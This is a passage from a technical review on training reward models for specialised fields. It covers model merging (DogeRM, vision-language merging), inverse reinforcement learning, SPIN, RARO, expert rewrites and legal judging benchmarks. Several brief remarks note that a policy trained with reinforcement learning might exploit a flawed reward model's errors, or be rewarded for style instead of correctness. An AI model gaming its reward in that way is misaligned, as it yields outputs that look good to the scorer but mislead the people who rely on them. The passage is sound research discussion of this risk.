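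Merging also changed how far chosen answers outscored rejected ones on average. In mathematics, this margin grew at first and then shrank as $\lambda$ increased. In code, it shrank throughout, even at values of $\lambda$ where accuracy was higher than before merging. A developer might therefore have to rescale the scores before using them in reinforcement learning.

A developer with enough labelled pairs to choose $\lambda$ could train on them instead of merging, but merging looks far more effective. When the researchers fine-tuned the original Llama-based reward model on the Auto-J mathematics pairs, results barely changed, going from 68.2% to 68.7% on RewardBench mathematics and from 35.3% to 35.2% on GSM8K. Training on the Auto-J code pairs was equally ineffective on other tests.

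But the fine-tuned models had very little training. Nearly all of the published Auto-J scores are consistent with sets of only 32 mathematics pairs and 84 code pairs. At the stated batch size of 8, a single pass over these sets would take 4 updates for mathematics and 11 for code. The learning rate was also a tenth of that used for the original reward model. Puri and Prakash needed 1,000 pairs and 63 updates to overturn a reward model's preferences. The comparison is fair for a developer who has only a few dozen pairs, but it doesn't show what fine-tuning on a thousand would achieve.

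The small sets also limit what Auto-J shows about merging. If there are 32 mathematics pairs, the rise from 84.4% to 87.5% is just one more pair ranked correctly. And if Auto-J were used to choose $\lambda$, as the researchers suggest, its scores would no longer be an independent test of the method.

DogeRM's experiments don't include a stronger competitor, a reward model built directly on MetaMath or MAmmoTH. A developer would add a scoring layer to the mathematics model and train it on the same general preferences. This would require no preference pairs from mathematics, but would take perhaps another 8 hours of computing.

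Khan and colleagues ran a related comparison with their small multiple-choice model. Averaging four specialists kept 52% of their gains and TIES kept 64%, while a single model trained on all the specialists' data achieved 116% to 120% of those gains. Training may therefore beat merging whenever it is feasible, although training on pooled data isn't quite the same as training a reward model on top of a specialist.

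### Was it domain knowledge?

Lin and colleagues argue that domain knowledge moved into the reward model, because each domain model helped most in its own field. Their results on RewardBench mathematics fit this claim. MetaMath added 11.4 points and MAmmoTH added 17.0, while the programming model added only 3.6.

Their programming results don't fit it nearly as well. Merging in MetaMath raised the RewardBench code score by 6.8 points, more than the 5.4 points from the model trained on code. The programming model led on Auto-J code, but apparently by only two pairs out of 84.

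Mathematics and programming do have a lot in common, so each kind of training could plausibly help with the other. There is also an explanation that involves no domain knowledge at all. In terms of task vectors, the transformer layers of the merged model are

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_0 + 0.35\,\tau_{\text{SFT}} + 0.65\,\tau_{\text{RM}}$$

so every merge also removes 35% of what the reward model learned from its own training. Suppose general preferences had taught it to favour long answers too strongly. Scaling back that training could help in mathematics and code whatever the other model contained.

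Something similar happens with image classifiers. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) averaged a fine-tuned classifier equally with its starting model. Accuracy rose by more than 7 percentage points on average across five datasets that differed from the training images, and by 0.4 points on images like those used in training. *Model soups* (2022) found that moving already averaged models back towards their starting point further improved accuracy on unfamiliar images.

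In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025), averaging with the starting model helped where that model was already good at the task, but gave no benefit on iWildCam, a dataset where it did poorly. Plain Llama 2 has never learned to score answers, so it seems closer to the iWildCam case, but a reward model differs enough from an image classifier that either result is possible.

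None of the DogeRM runs included the obvious control, which is to merge the reward model with plain Llama 2 at $\lambda = 0.35$. The two-weight example can't show what this control would find, because shrinking the weights of a linear model never changes which of two answers scores higher. With a base model of (0, 0), the merged weights would be (0.65, 0), and the wrong answer would still score higher, 0.39 to 0.13. In a deep network, however, shrinking the changes from the base model can alter the order.

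All three merges shrink the reward model's own changes by the same 35%, so shrinkage can't by itself explain why merging in MAmmoTH scored 13.4 points higher on RewardBench mathematics than merging in the programming model. Shrinkage could explain a large part of the coding gains, which were similar whichever model was merged. The evidence for field-specific transfer is therefore good in mathematics but weak in programming.

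Even in mathematics, some of the benchmark gain may come from style. In RewardBench, the chosen mathematics answer is a reference solution and the rejected one is a wrong solution by GPT-4. A model trained on many worked solutions might favour text that looks like a reference solution, whether or not the reasoning is correct. This would fit the Mistral results, where accuracy rose by 30 points on RewardBench but by only 2.4 on GSM8K and apparently by one pair on Auto-J. These tests have different scales and ceilings, so the contrast is only suggestive. The GSM8K results are more reliable evidence because one model wrote all the candidate answers, so it is harder for the reward model to improve its accuracy by recognising an author's style.

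The results on the code pairs are also hard to explain by style, since the two programs are often almost identical. In one task, the program must count how many times someone has to lower buckets to empty a row of wells. If each bucket holds 2 units and the wells contain 2, 0, 4 and 3, the answer is 5. The only difference between the programs is that the chosen one rounds up for each well and returns 5, while the rejected one rounds down and returns 4. The original reward model scored the faulty program higher, and the merged model scored the correct one higher.

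Merging also made the reward model wrong on four code problems that it had judged correctly before. One problem was to return the derivative of a polynomial as a list of coefficients. The merged model preferred a program that left an extra zero at the start of the list because it did not drop the entry for the constant term. This problem is elementary, so the merge did not add a dependable understanding of mathematics.

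### Text preferences in a model that sees images

The same arithmetic can transfer preferences instead of knowledge. Preference data that include images are expensive to collect, but reward models trained on text are easier to find. In *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) combined Llama 3.2 11B Vision, a vision-language model that answers questions about images, with Tulu-2.5-RM, a text reward model. Both descend from Llama 3.1 8B.

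To build the merged model, Li and colleagues kept the parts of the vision-language model that process images and pass the result to the language model. They also kept the text reward model's scoring layer, and merged the transformer layers and embeddings that the two models had in common. They tested weighted averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE as merging methods, and compared the results with each original model, random choice, and a two-stage system in which the vision-language model described the image in words for the text reward model.

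VL-RewardBench consists of answer pairs about images. The best-of-8 tests were TextVQA, which has questions about text in pictures, and MMMU-Pro, a harder test of reasoning. The figures are percentages.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | TextVQA | MMMU-Pro, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 48.2 | 29.2 |
| Vision-language model alone | 42.9 | 46.4 | 28.8 |
| Text reward model alone | 38.9 | 42.6 | 29.8 |
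| Image description, then text reward model | 43.8 | 43.2 | 30.9 |
| Weighted average | 51.0 | 54.7 | 27.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 57.9 | 59.0 | 31.0 |
| TIES | 56.2 | 64.2 | 29.1 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 59.7 | 58.8 | 30.3 |

On the first two tests, merging two judges that were each worse than guessing produced one that was better than guessing. The merging method mattered a lot. On VL-RewardBench, a weighted average, the only method DogeRM used, was just 1 point better than guessing, while the best merge was nearly 10 points better. The differences on MMMU-Pro are too small to conclude much from.

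To check that the merged models were using the images, Li and colleagues removed the images from the input. The score of the model that combined DARE with task arithmetic fell from 59.7% to 44.5% on VL-RewardBench and from 58.8% to 36.2% on TextVQA. On MMMU-Pro it rose slightly, from 30.3% to 32.1%. The researchers think that test depends more on whether the reasoning in an answer is coherent.

Task arithmetic can avoid shrinkage because its two scales don't have to sum to 1, so a merge can keep both sets of changes at full strength. For DARE with task arithmetic, Li and colleagues tried scales of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 and found that the choice had no significant effect on VL-RewardBench. The merge therefore worked about as well there at full strength. This makes it more plausible that merging can combine two different abilities, though it doesn't show what happened in DogeRM.

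Merging does not fully replace training. *Learning What Matters* (2026) lists three trained reward models of 7 billion parameters that score 73.0%, 66.2% and 50.2% on VL-RewardBench. The best merge scores 59.7%, which beats only the weakest. Text preferences can also help during ordinary training. *BaseReward* (2025) found this by adding text-only pairs to the training data of a multimodal reward model. Li and colleagues' merging method needs no training, but it does need some preference data, because they used 400 examples from a multimodal preference dataset to choose their merging settings.

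### Conditions the experiments leave out

Lin and colleagues tested only models with 7 billion parameters, and only in mathematics and programming. The reward models and domain models also had to share an architecture and a base model. This is a serious restriction in practice, because a developer using a newer reward model needs a domain model built on the same base. For example, a medical model tuned from Llama can't be merged into a reward model built on Qwen.

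The requirement also excludes models whose weights are private, including the three best judges in the legal benchmark of Huang and colleagues.

Neither DogeRM nor the vision-language project used a merged model for reinforcement learning. Both teams cite the training's sensitivity to its settings and their limited computing power. Best-of-16 is a much less demanding test because the policy doesn't learn from the scores. If averaging has made the reward model less accurate on unusual inputs, a policy trained against it might learn to exploit those errors over thousands of updates.

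*UMM-RM* (2025) splits parts of a reward model into several experts, trains them and averages them back into an ordinary network. In reinforcement learning, the averaged model was harder to exploit than a standard one, as judged by a larger reward model. This is some indirect reassurance, but all the experts had learned to score answers from preference data, so it doesn't show that adding a model that only writes answers would be equally safe.

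### Medicine, law and finance

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have merged a medical, legal or financial model into a reward model. Researchers in these fields have instead merged models that answer questions. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues merged their healthcare models with the official instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen to combine medical knowledge with better general instruction following. They chose DARE with TIES after their own comparisons.

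*A Novel Hierarchical Integration Method for Efficient Model Merging in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports the opposite ranking. Task arithmetic and plain averaging did best, and DARE with TIES did much worse at its default settings, apparently because it discarded too many of the weight changes. No merged model beat the original base model on a professional medicine test. A developer merging a medical reward model would therefore have to compare methods again, using a validation set large enough to detect differences between them.

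Merging can also damage a model's ability to reason. In *RCP-Merging*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined models that write long chains of reasoning with models for biomedicine and finance. They report that existing merging methods weakened the reasoning and sometimes produced gibberish. Their method protects the weights that matter most for reasoning, and it improved results in the two fields by 9.5% and 9.2% over earlier methods. Similar damage would be harder to notice in a reward model that outputs only a score, because there is no text to inspect.

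*An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer* (2026) used both merging and reinforcement learning, but kept them separate. It merged a clinical language model with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then trained the result on treatment guidelines and case reports. Its reward function, designed with oncologists, gave credit for a specific drug regimen only if the model had first identified the right type of treatment. Other teams have built specialised reward models by constructing labels. *GFRIEND* (2025) made medical preference pairs from an online consultation dataset, and *Fin-PRM* (2025) scored financial reasoning partly by whether it reached the known answer.

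The models needed for a first medical test already exist. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues built healthcare models on Llama 3.1, and one of the Skywork reward models in the legal benchmark is also built on Llama 3.1. With models of matching size, the merge would take little computing. Finding enough expert-judged pairs to choose $\lambda$ and test the merged model would be harder, although the 7,034 pairs from Lyu and colleagues' physicians could serve.

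Success in mathematics is only a modest reason to expect success in law or medicine. A judge can often find an error in a mathematics solution by following the steps, but may need to know what Article 22 contains to assess a legal answer, or one particular number to assess a prescription. Neither GSM8K nor RewardBench measures whether isolated facts like these survive when the domain model contributes only a third of the weights.

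## Learning a reward from demonstrations

Merging uses demonstrations indirectly, through a model already trained on them. A developer can also train the reward model directly on the demonstrations by pairing each expert answer with a worse one. The easiest source of worse answers is the policy being trained. The developer samples its answer to the same question, labels the expert's answer as chosen and the policy's as rejected, and trains the reward model with the usual pairwise loss. For the fragile X question, the chosen answer would be the one from MedQuAD and the rejected answer would be the policy's.

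Labelling the expert's answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected produces preference data without anyone having to compare answers. The rejected answers are on-policy, and the developer can replace them whenever the model changes while keeping the expert's answers. But the label assumes that the expert's answer is always better, which is usually safe while the model is weak and becomes less safe as it improves.

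### Finding the reward behind the answers

A reward model trained once on these pairs soon goes out of date, because a policy that learns from it stops making the mistakes in the stored answers. *Inverse reinforcement learning* can keep the reward model up to date as the policy changes. It starts with an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward under which that behaviour is nearly optimal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that scores well.

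Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, and Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, set up the problem for language models in the same way. For any reward $r$, the standard objective (average reward minus $\beta$ times the distance from a reference model) has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

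The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward answers. $Z(x)$ is the total that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The goal is to find the reward whose best policy gives the expert's answer $y^E$ the highest probability, so the quantity to maximise is

$$\log \pi_r(y^E \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^E \mid x) + \frac{r(x, y^E)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

Changing the reward model's weights affects the last two terms. The gradient of $\log Z(x)$ is the average gradient of $r/\beta$ over the policy's own answers, which gives

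$$\nabla \log \pi_r(y^E \mid x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla r(x, y^E) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_r}\big[\nabla r(x, y)\big]\Big)$$

The first term raises the score of the expert's answer, and the second lowers the score of each of the policy's answers in proportion to how often the policy gives it. Training alternates between updating the policy by reinforcement learning on the current reward and training the reward model to distinguish the expert's answers from the policy's new ones. For the reward model's update, Zeng and colleagues use the pairwise loss from ordinary preference training, with the expert's answer always chosen.

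Alternating fully between reward and policy training takes a lot of computation because it requires two models and repeated sampling. When Li and colleagues experimented with a separate reward model, they trained it once over the whole dataset and then trained the policy once. They estimate that this takes about twice the computing time of SFT, plus the time to generate the answers.

### One update by hand

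Suppose the expert gives answer A to a question, while the policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each answer has its own adjustable reward, with $\beta = 1$ and a step size of 1. Each reward then changes by the expert's probability for that answer minus the policy's.

| Answer | Expert | Policy | Change in reward | Policy after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.68 |
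| B | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.18 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.14 |

The last column multiplies each old probability by $e$ to the power of the change and rescales the results to sum to 1. This update is sensible if B and C are both wrong. But the update would be the same if B were another correct account of the FMR1 gene and C put the gene on the wrong chromosome. B's reward would still fall further than C's, because the policy gives B more often.

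If half of all experts would answer B, a second demonstration could fix this. The average change for B would then be 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. But exam keys and court rulings normally give only one answer to each question.

A real reward model scores features that many answers share, rather than giving each answer a separate reward, and this partly protects B. Suppose the model has two features, one for being correct (A and B have it) and one for sounding like the expert (only A has it). Each feature's weight changes by the expert's average on that feature minus the policy's. The change is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for correctness and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for sounding like the expert.

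If both weights started at zero, the rewards are now 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C. B ranks above C, as it should, although its probability falls from 0.30 to 0.23 because A's reward rises much more. However, style has received the larger weight. Training adds the most weight to whatever most clearly separates the expert from the policy, and a competent policy may differ from an expert more in style than in accuracy.

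### Self-play fine-tuning

*Self-play fine-tuning* (SPIN), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes the separate reward model. It follows from the formula for the best policy. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

An answer's reward is therefore the logarithm of how much more probable the policy has made it, plus a term that depends only on the question. That term cancels when the loss subtracts one answer's reward from another's. With the model at the start of the round, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, as the reference, and an answer $y'$ sampled from it, the pairwise loss becomes

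$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^E \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^E \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the DPO loss with a demonstration as the chosen answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. At the start of a round, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the expert's answer more probable, the model's earlier answer less probable, or both. The new model then writes the rejected answers for the next round.

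Li and colleagues derived nearly the same algorithm from inverse reinforcement learning. In their version, the developer chooses how often to sample new answers, and SPIN is the special case with one batch of samples per round.

The derivation also implies that SPIN is closer to SFT than it looks. If the samples always come from the current policy and training follows the exact gradient of the likelihood, the term for the model's own answers averages to zero, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1 and raising some lowers others by the same total. Only the SFT gradient remains. Any advantage of SPIN over SFT must come from the practical version, which uses slightly old samples and gives less weight to pairs it has already separated.

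Restricting the rewards that a separate reward model can assign can also change what the policy learns. Li and colleagues consider three answers with equal probability under the reference model, only one of which is demonstrated. SFT would eventually give the demonstrated answer a probability of 1. If rewards must lie between 0 and $R$, its probability can't exceed $e^{R/\beta}/(2 + e^{R/\beta})$, which is 79% when $R/\beta = 2$. The other two answers keep some probability, which is useful if one of them is also correct.

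### Results in general chat

Li and colleagues first checked whether training on good answers alone teaches a model to recognise bad ones. They trained only on the chosen answers from Anthropic's human preference data. On test pairs, SFT on average gave the rejected answers a higher probability than the chosen ones. Both of their inverse reinforcement learning methods gave the chosen answers the higher probability.

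Gains on ordinary tests of ability were small. Two rounds of SPIN raised the six-test average of a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT from 59.5% to 61.0%. Sampling new answers more often also gave 61.0% at best. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the best setting gained 0.4 points.

Zeng and colleagues trained a policy and a separate reward model, both starting from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The chosen answers came from UltraChat, a set of general conversations, and the rejected answers came from the current policy. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, whose answer pairs the models had not seen.

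| Source of the reward | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.3 | 50.1 | 62.2 | 74.1 | 55.9 |
| SPIN, second round | 22.4 | 52.1 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 38.9 |
| Separate reward model, first round | 83.4 | 58.6 | 50.2 | 81.7 | 68.5 |
| Separate reward model, second round | 79.6 | 62.7 | 48.9 | 87.9 | 69.8 |

A reward model trained without human comparisons ranked about 70% of the pairs correctly, but its safety score was below 50%. UltraChat probably contains few refusals of harmful requests, so training gave the model little basis for scoring refusals highly. Demonstrations from a specialised field could leave similar gaps. For example, doctors' published replies may rarely say that a question needs an in-person examination.

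The reward implied by SPIN did much worse than guessing on chat and reasoning. It equals a change in the probability of a particular text, so wording and length can easily dominate it. SPIN's policy was also unstable in this experiment. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, rose from 5.4 to 6.2 in the first round and fell to 3.3 in the second, while the policy trained with the separate reward reached 6.6. Li and colleagues did not see this drop in their second round, so the outcome seems to depend on the settings. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also favours inverse reinforcement learning over demonstrations alone, but it uses the same Mistral model and UltraChat data, so it adds little independent evidence.

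Some of these demonstrations were produced or selected with the help of human preferences. In a second experiment, on summarising Reddit posts, Zeng and colleagues used as expert answers 10,000 summaries by a 6.9-billion-parameter model that had itself learned from human preferences. GPT-4o preferred the small policy's summaries to the large model's 24% of the time after SFT and 33% after inverse reinforcement learning. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a reward model trained on human preferences selected the 10,000 best demonstrations and later scored the results. A field with no preference data would not have this help.

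### Recognising the author

The main objection to these methods is that a reward model can reduce its loss by learning who wrote an answer instead of how good it is, because every chosen answer comes from one source and every rejected answer from another. An expert may write shorter sentences, cite statutes in a particular format or leave out the friendly closing line that chatbots add. The model can use these differences to identify the author, even though they don't make the answer more correct.

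Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, measured the gap between the two abilities. They trained a small classifier to distinguish answers by GPT-5.1, the expert, from answers by GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model. The answers were for adults in one case and for children in the other. Given one answer from each model, the classifier would score the expert's higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children.

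The researchers then used it to choose the best of 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B, so all the candidates came from the same model. Leaving out ties, a judge model preferred the selected answer to a random candidate only 58% of the time. Wiliński and colleagues think a lack of variety among the 16 answers limited the benefit, which is plausible. The result is still a reason not to treat high accuracy on expert-against-model pairs as evidence of good judgment. The medical judges that Ding and colleagues trained on answers from a large and a small model, described earlier, also gained little.

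One way to reduce the problem is to take both answers in each pair from versions of the same model. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, first trained a model on demonstrations with SFT. They then used the trained model's answers as chosen and the original model's answers as rejected, and did not use the demonstrations in the reward training. The two versions differ mainly in what the model learned from SFT.

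Sun and van der Schaar used about 43,000 demonstrations of helpful answers with Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, and about 26,000 demonstrations of harmless answers with GPT-2. In best-of-n tests, these same-author pairs produced a better reward model than pairs that contained the demonstrations. On the helpfulness task, GPT-4 preferred the answers this reward model selected to ordinary answers from the SFT model in 93% of cases. Against answers selected by a reward model trained on human preferences, they won 32% of comparisons, lost 38% and tied the rest. On the harmlessness task, they won 42% and lost 23%.

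GPT-4 also wrote all the demonstrations, so a reward for sounding like GPT-4 would have scored well with this judge. Separate reward models gave similar results, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation. Same-author pairs also replace an expert's answer with a model's imitation of it, which matters more in specialised fields. If the model invents a dose, the chosen answer contains that dose. SFT may also have changed the model's style more than its accuracy, in which case the new pairs teach style again.

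Another approach is to limit the reward model's inputs. Wiliński and colleagues gave their classifier only eight numbers per answer, so it couldn't reward particular phrasing: another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the answer's length, and its mix of topics. They also retrained the classifier on new policy answers during reinforcement learning, so a difference from the demonstrations stopped affecting the reward once the policy had eliminated it.

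The method improved on SFT when used this way. With 4,000 demonstrations, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its original version in 79.0% of decided comparisons after SFT alone and in 85.8% after SFT and the learned reward. With only 500 demonstrations, the figures were 57.9% and 65.5%, which is encouraging for fields with little data. Maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores after SFT instead reduced the win rate to 73.8%. The demonstrations therefore supplied useful information about how much of each quality a good answer has.

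This method uses demonstrations to weight a list of features, while Nath and colleagues used expert preferences to weight a similar list. Both methods are limited because they need another model to measure each feature correctly.

### When the policy is also right

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) addresses the case in which answer B is correct. The method counts the policy's whole solution as a good example if the final answer matches the expert's. Solutions with a different final answer count as bad, and so do copies of the expert's solution with errors deliberately inserted. The good and bad examples both contain text from the expert and the policy, so authorship is a much less useful clue to whether an example is good.

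The trained reward can score each token or only the finished solution. On GSM8K, scoring the finished solution raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B to 85.8%, compared with 70.1% after SFT. Scoring every token gave only 38.4%, so more detailed feedback isn't necessarily better. Across three models and three datasets, the best version of the reward beat SFT in seven of the nine combinations, though choosing the best of three versions each time biases the comparison in the method's favour.

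The gains were smaller on MedReason, a dataset of clinical questions with reasoning that models wrote and doctors checked. Qwen3-4B scored between 68.9% and 69.2% with the three versions, against 67.4% after SFT, a difference well within the margin of error. For Llama 3.1 8B, SFT remained ahead at 79.5%. Fanconi and colleagues say the method needs no external verifier, but matching final answers serves much the same purpose. Matching suits an exam question with four options better than a letter of legal advice, where two sound answers may share no sentence. It also treats a solution as a good example when bad reasoning happens to reach the right answer.

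*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method that doesn't require matching answers. One language model serves as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic reasons about that answer and the expert's, then either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic receives a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy receives 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's.

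A tie earns both the critic and the policy partial credit. One good setting gave the critic 0.55 for a tie, so a critic that is less than 55% sure earns more on average by declaring a tie than by guessing. Partial credit also means the policy is penalised less for an answer B that is as good as A. The critic also trains on stored answers from earlier in training so that it doesn't forget old mistakes.

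Cai and colleagues tested RARO with Qwen2.5 models on three tasks: combining four numbers to make 24, a broad set of harder mathematics problems called DeepMath, and writing poems. GPT-5 judged each poem against an expert's. The table gives percentages.

| Training | Make 24, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Wins against expert poems, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
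| SFT | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Three rounds of DPO, expert against model | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7 | 66.2 | Not applicable |

The method in the third row is close to SPIN, and it did worse on DeepMath than no training, so using demonstrations as chosen answers isn't enough by itself. The design of the critic also matters a great deal. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, RARO scored 41.3% on DeepMath, compared with 35.7% for SFT. RARO scored 36.9% without the side-by-side comparison, 35.9% without the critic's written reasoning, and 38.6% without ties.

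The critic was also useful as a judge: when it ran a knockout tournament among 16 of the policy's own answers, the small model's DeepMath accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%. Because the policy wrote all 16 answers, the critic must have learned more than how to tell expert answers from the policy's. In mathematics, though, a critic that can reason may be able to work out the solution. Many questions in medicine and law depend on facts that reasoning alone can't supply, and Cai and colleagues didn't test either field.

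### Scoring samples against reference answers

A demonstration can also be used to label a preference pair without being one of the two answers. For a legal training set, Huang and colleagues scored model answers against a reference answer and paired the best with the worst. Both answers then come from models, and a correct model answer can be the chosen one if the scorer recognises that it agrees with the reference. The scorer is the weak point because it has to judge whether two different texts agree in substance.

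About 33,000 of the 39,000 pairs came from judicial exam questions and 6,000 from LegalDelta, an existing legal dataset. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the older Qwen2.5-7B as both discriminative and generative reward models. The generative versions wrote out their verdicts and were rewarded for picking the right answer. The table gives accuracy on their 1,331 test pairs.

| Reward model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
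|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, no training | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Discriminative, 6,000 pairs | 68.4% | 73.0% |
| Discriminative, 39,000 pairs | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Generative, 6,000 pairs | 76.2% | 63.8% |
| Generative, 39,000 pairs | 79.0% | 70.8% |

With the full set, discriminative training made Qwen3-8B slightly worse than simply prompting it, but improved Qwen2.5-7B by nearly 7 points. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that Qwen3-8B was already much more accurate when prompted. The prompted models were 10 points apart, while both discriminative models ended near 73%. Discriminative training replaces prompted judgments with scores from a layer that starts untrained, and 39,000 pairs were probably only enough to bring either model to about that level.

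The generative versions kept whatever judging ability they already had. With 39,000 pairs, Qwen3-8B gained 3.3 points and Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.0, and the model that started stronger finished well ahead. Part of the gain in the discriminative version of Qwen2.5-7B may also come from the easier task of scoring one answer at a time.

Qwen3-8B probably declined because the legal set was too small or too narrow. The loss of written reasoning doesn't seem to explain the decline, since the model scored 76.6% as a prompted judge with its reasoning mode off, about the same as with it on. Discriminative models can also score above 73%, since the Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B reached 78.1% with far more training pairs.

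The results by type of task support the second possibility. Discriminative training on the mostly exam-based pairs raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on legal knowledge by 2 points but lowered it by 7.6 points on analysis and 4.4 on writing. Exam questions have little in common with drafting an indictment. Generative training on the same pairs improved both analysis and writing, perhaps because the model had learned to use its existing knowledge more carefully when comparing answers. These are single training runs, so small differences mean little.

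Showing the same reference answers to an untrained Qwen3-8B while it judged raised its accuracy to 82.3%, more than any of the training did.

### Expert rewrites

Developers who are paying for new expert work can avoid part of the author problem by asking experts to correct a model's draft rather than write an answer from scratch. The corrected text serves as a demonstration for SFT, and it also forms a preference pair with the original draft. Cohere used expert rewrites in this way for Command A, its 2025 model for businesses.

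Suppose a model's draft about fragile X-associated tremor/ataxia syndrome is correct except that it gives the range as 55 to 300 repeats, and a geneticist changes 300 to 200. The texts are otherwise identical, so style can't explain the preference label, and the reward model can lower its loss only by distinguishing the two numbers. The rejected answer is also on-policy, so it contains a mistake the model made.

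How well this works depends on how the expert edits. If a geneticist rewrites every sentence of the draft, the two answers again differ in authorship, and tidying the grammar gives the reward model a clue that has nothing to do with genetics. A developer can limit both problems by asking for the smallest change that makes the answer correct. However, each such pair teaches only one correction. A reward model that has learned that 200 is right for this disorder still needs another source for the correct number for the next disorder.

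## Whether a model that knows a field can judge it

Each expert correction supplies one fact, but a model tuned on genetics may already contain the correct figures for many other disorders. Weight merging and prompting a domain-tuned model to compare answers both rely on that knowledge. They assume that a model that can answer a field's questions can also distinguish good answers from bad ones.

The assumption that a model can judge answers in a field it knows has an obvious basis. A model needs the same fact to write that the threshold for fragile X syndrome is 200 repeats as it does to recognise that 300 is wrong, so training that adds the fact should help with both tasks.

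A model that knows a field may still be poor at judging answers in it. Instruction data contains only good answers, so supervised fine-tuning on it gives the model no practice at spotting bad ones. Heavy training in one field can also weaken other skills a judge needs, such as following a judging prompt or keeping track of two long texts.

An early experiment supports the doubts. *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compares a reward model built from LLaMA-7B with one built from Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA-7B after SFT on 52,000 demonstrations. With the same preference training, the Alpaca version generally did worse. Cheng and colleagues suspect that Alpaca had fitted its demonstrations too closely. Those demonstrations were general ones from an older OpenAI model, so the result suggests that learning to imitate demonstrations may make a model a worse judge, but it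 doesn't test whether expertise in a field makes it a better one.

### A legal specialist as a judge

Huang and colleagues' legal benchmark is a better test because it includes LegalOne-8B, a model built for Chinese law. LegalOne picked the better answer in 74.7% of pairs, compared with 75.7% for the general model Qwen3-8B. Huang and colleagues infer that solving legal tasks and evaluating legal answers "are not necessarily related capabilities". Two details of the comparison affect whether this inference is sound.

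Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built LegalOne from the pretrained Qwen3 base model. They trained it further on about 100 billion tokens of text, 60% of it legal, then used 500,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and finished with reinforcement learning on five legal tasks. Qwen3-8B comes from the same base but went through its own developer's general post-training. Comparing the two models therefore doesn't show how legal training affects a finished general model. If LegalOne judges poorly, the reason may be that it never learned to judge in the first place.

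Huang and colleagues ran LegalOne with reasoning mode off, while Qwen3-8B's 75.7% comes from a run with it on. With it off, Qwen3-8B scored 76.6%, a difference of 1.9 points from LegalOne that could easily be chance.

Differences between types of task are much larger than the overall scores show. The table compares both models' judging scores, with reasoning mode off, to scores in the nearest category of LexEval, a test of legal ability that Li and colleagues used. All scores are out of 100.

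| Ability | LegalOne answering | Qwen3-8B answering | LegalOne judging | Qwen3-8B judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 62.7 | 49.6 | 83.5 | 75.5 |
| Understanding | 87.8 | 79.3 | 65.8 | 71.9 |
| Reasoning or analysis | 74.7 | 60.2 | 80.1 | 82.5 |
| Writing | 69.0 | 60.7 | 54.8 | 71.4 |

LegalOne gave better answers in all four categories but was a better judge only on knowledge. The two tests use different questions, and a larger Qwen model marked the writing answers, so the results are only roughly comparable.

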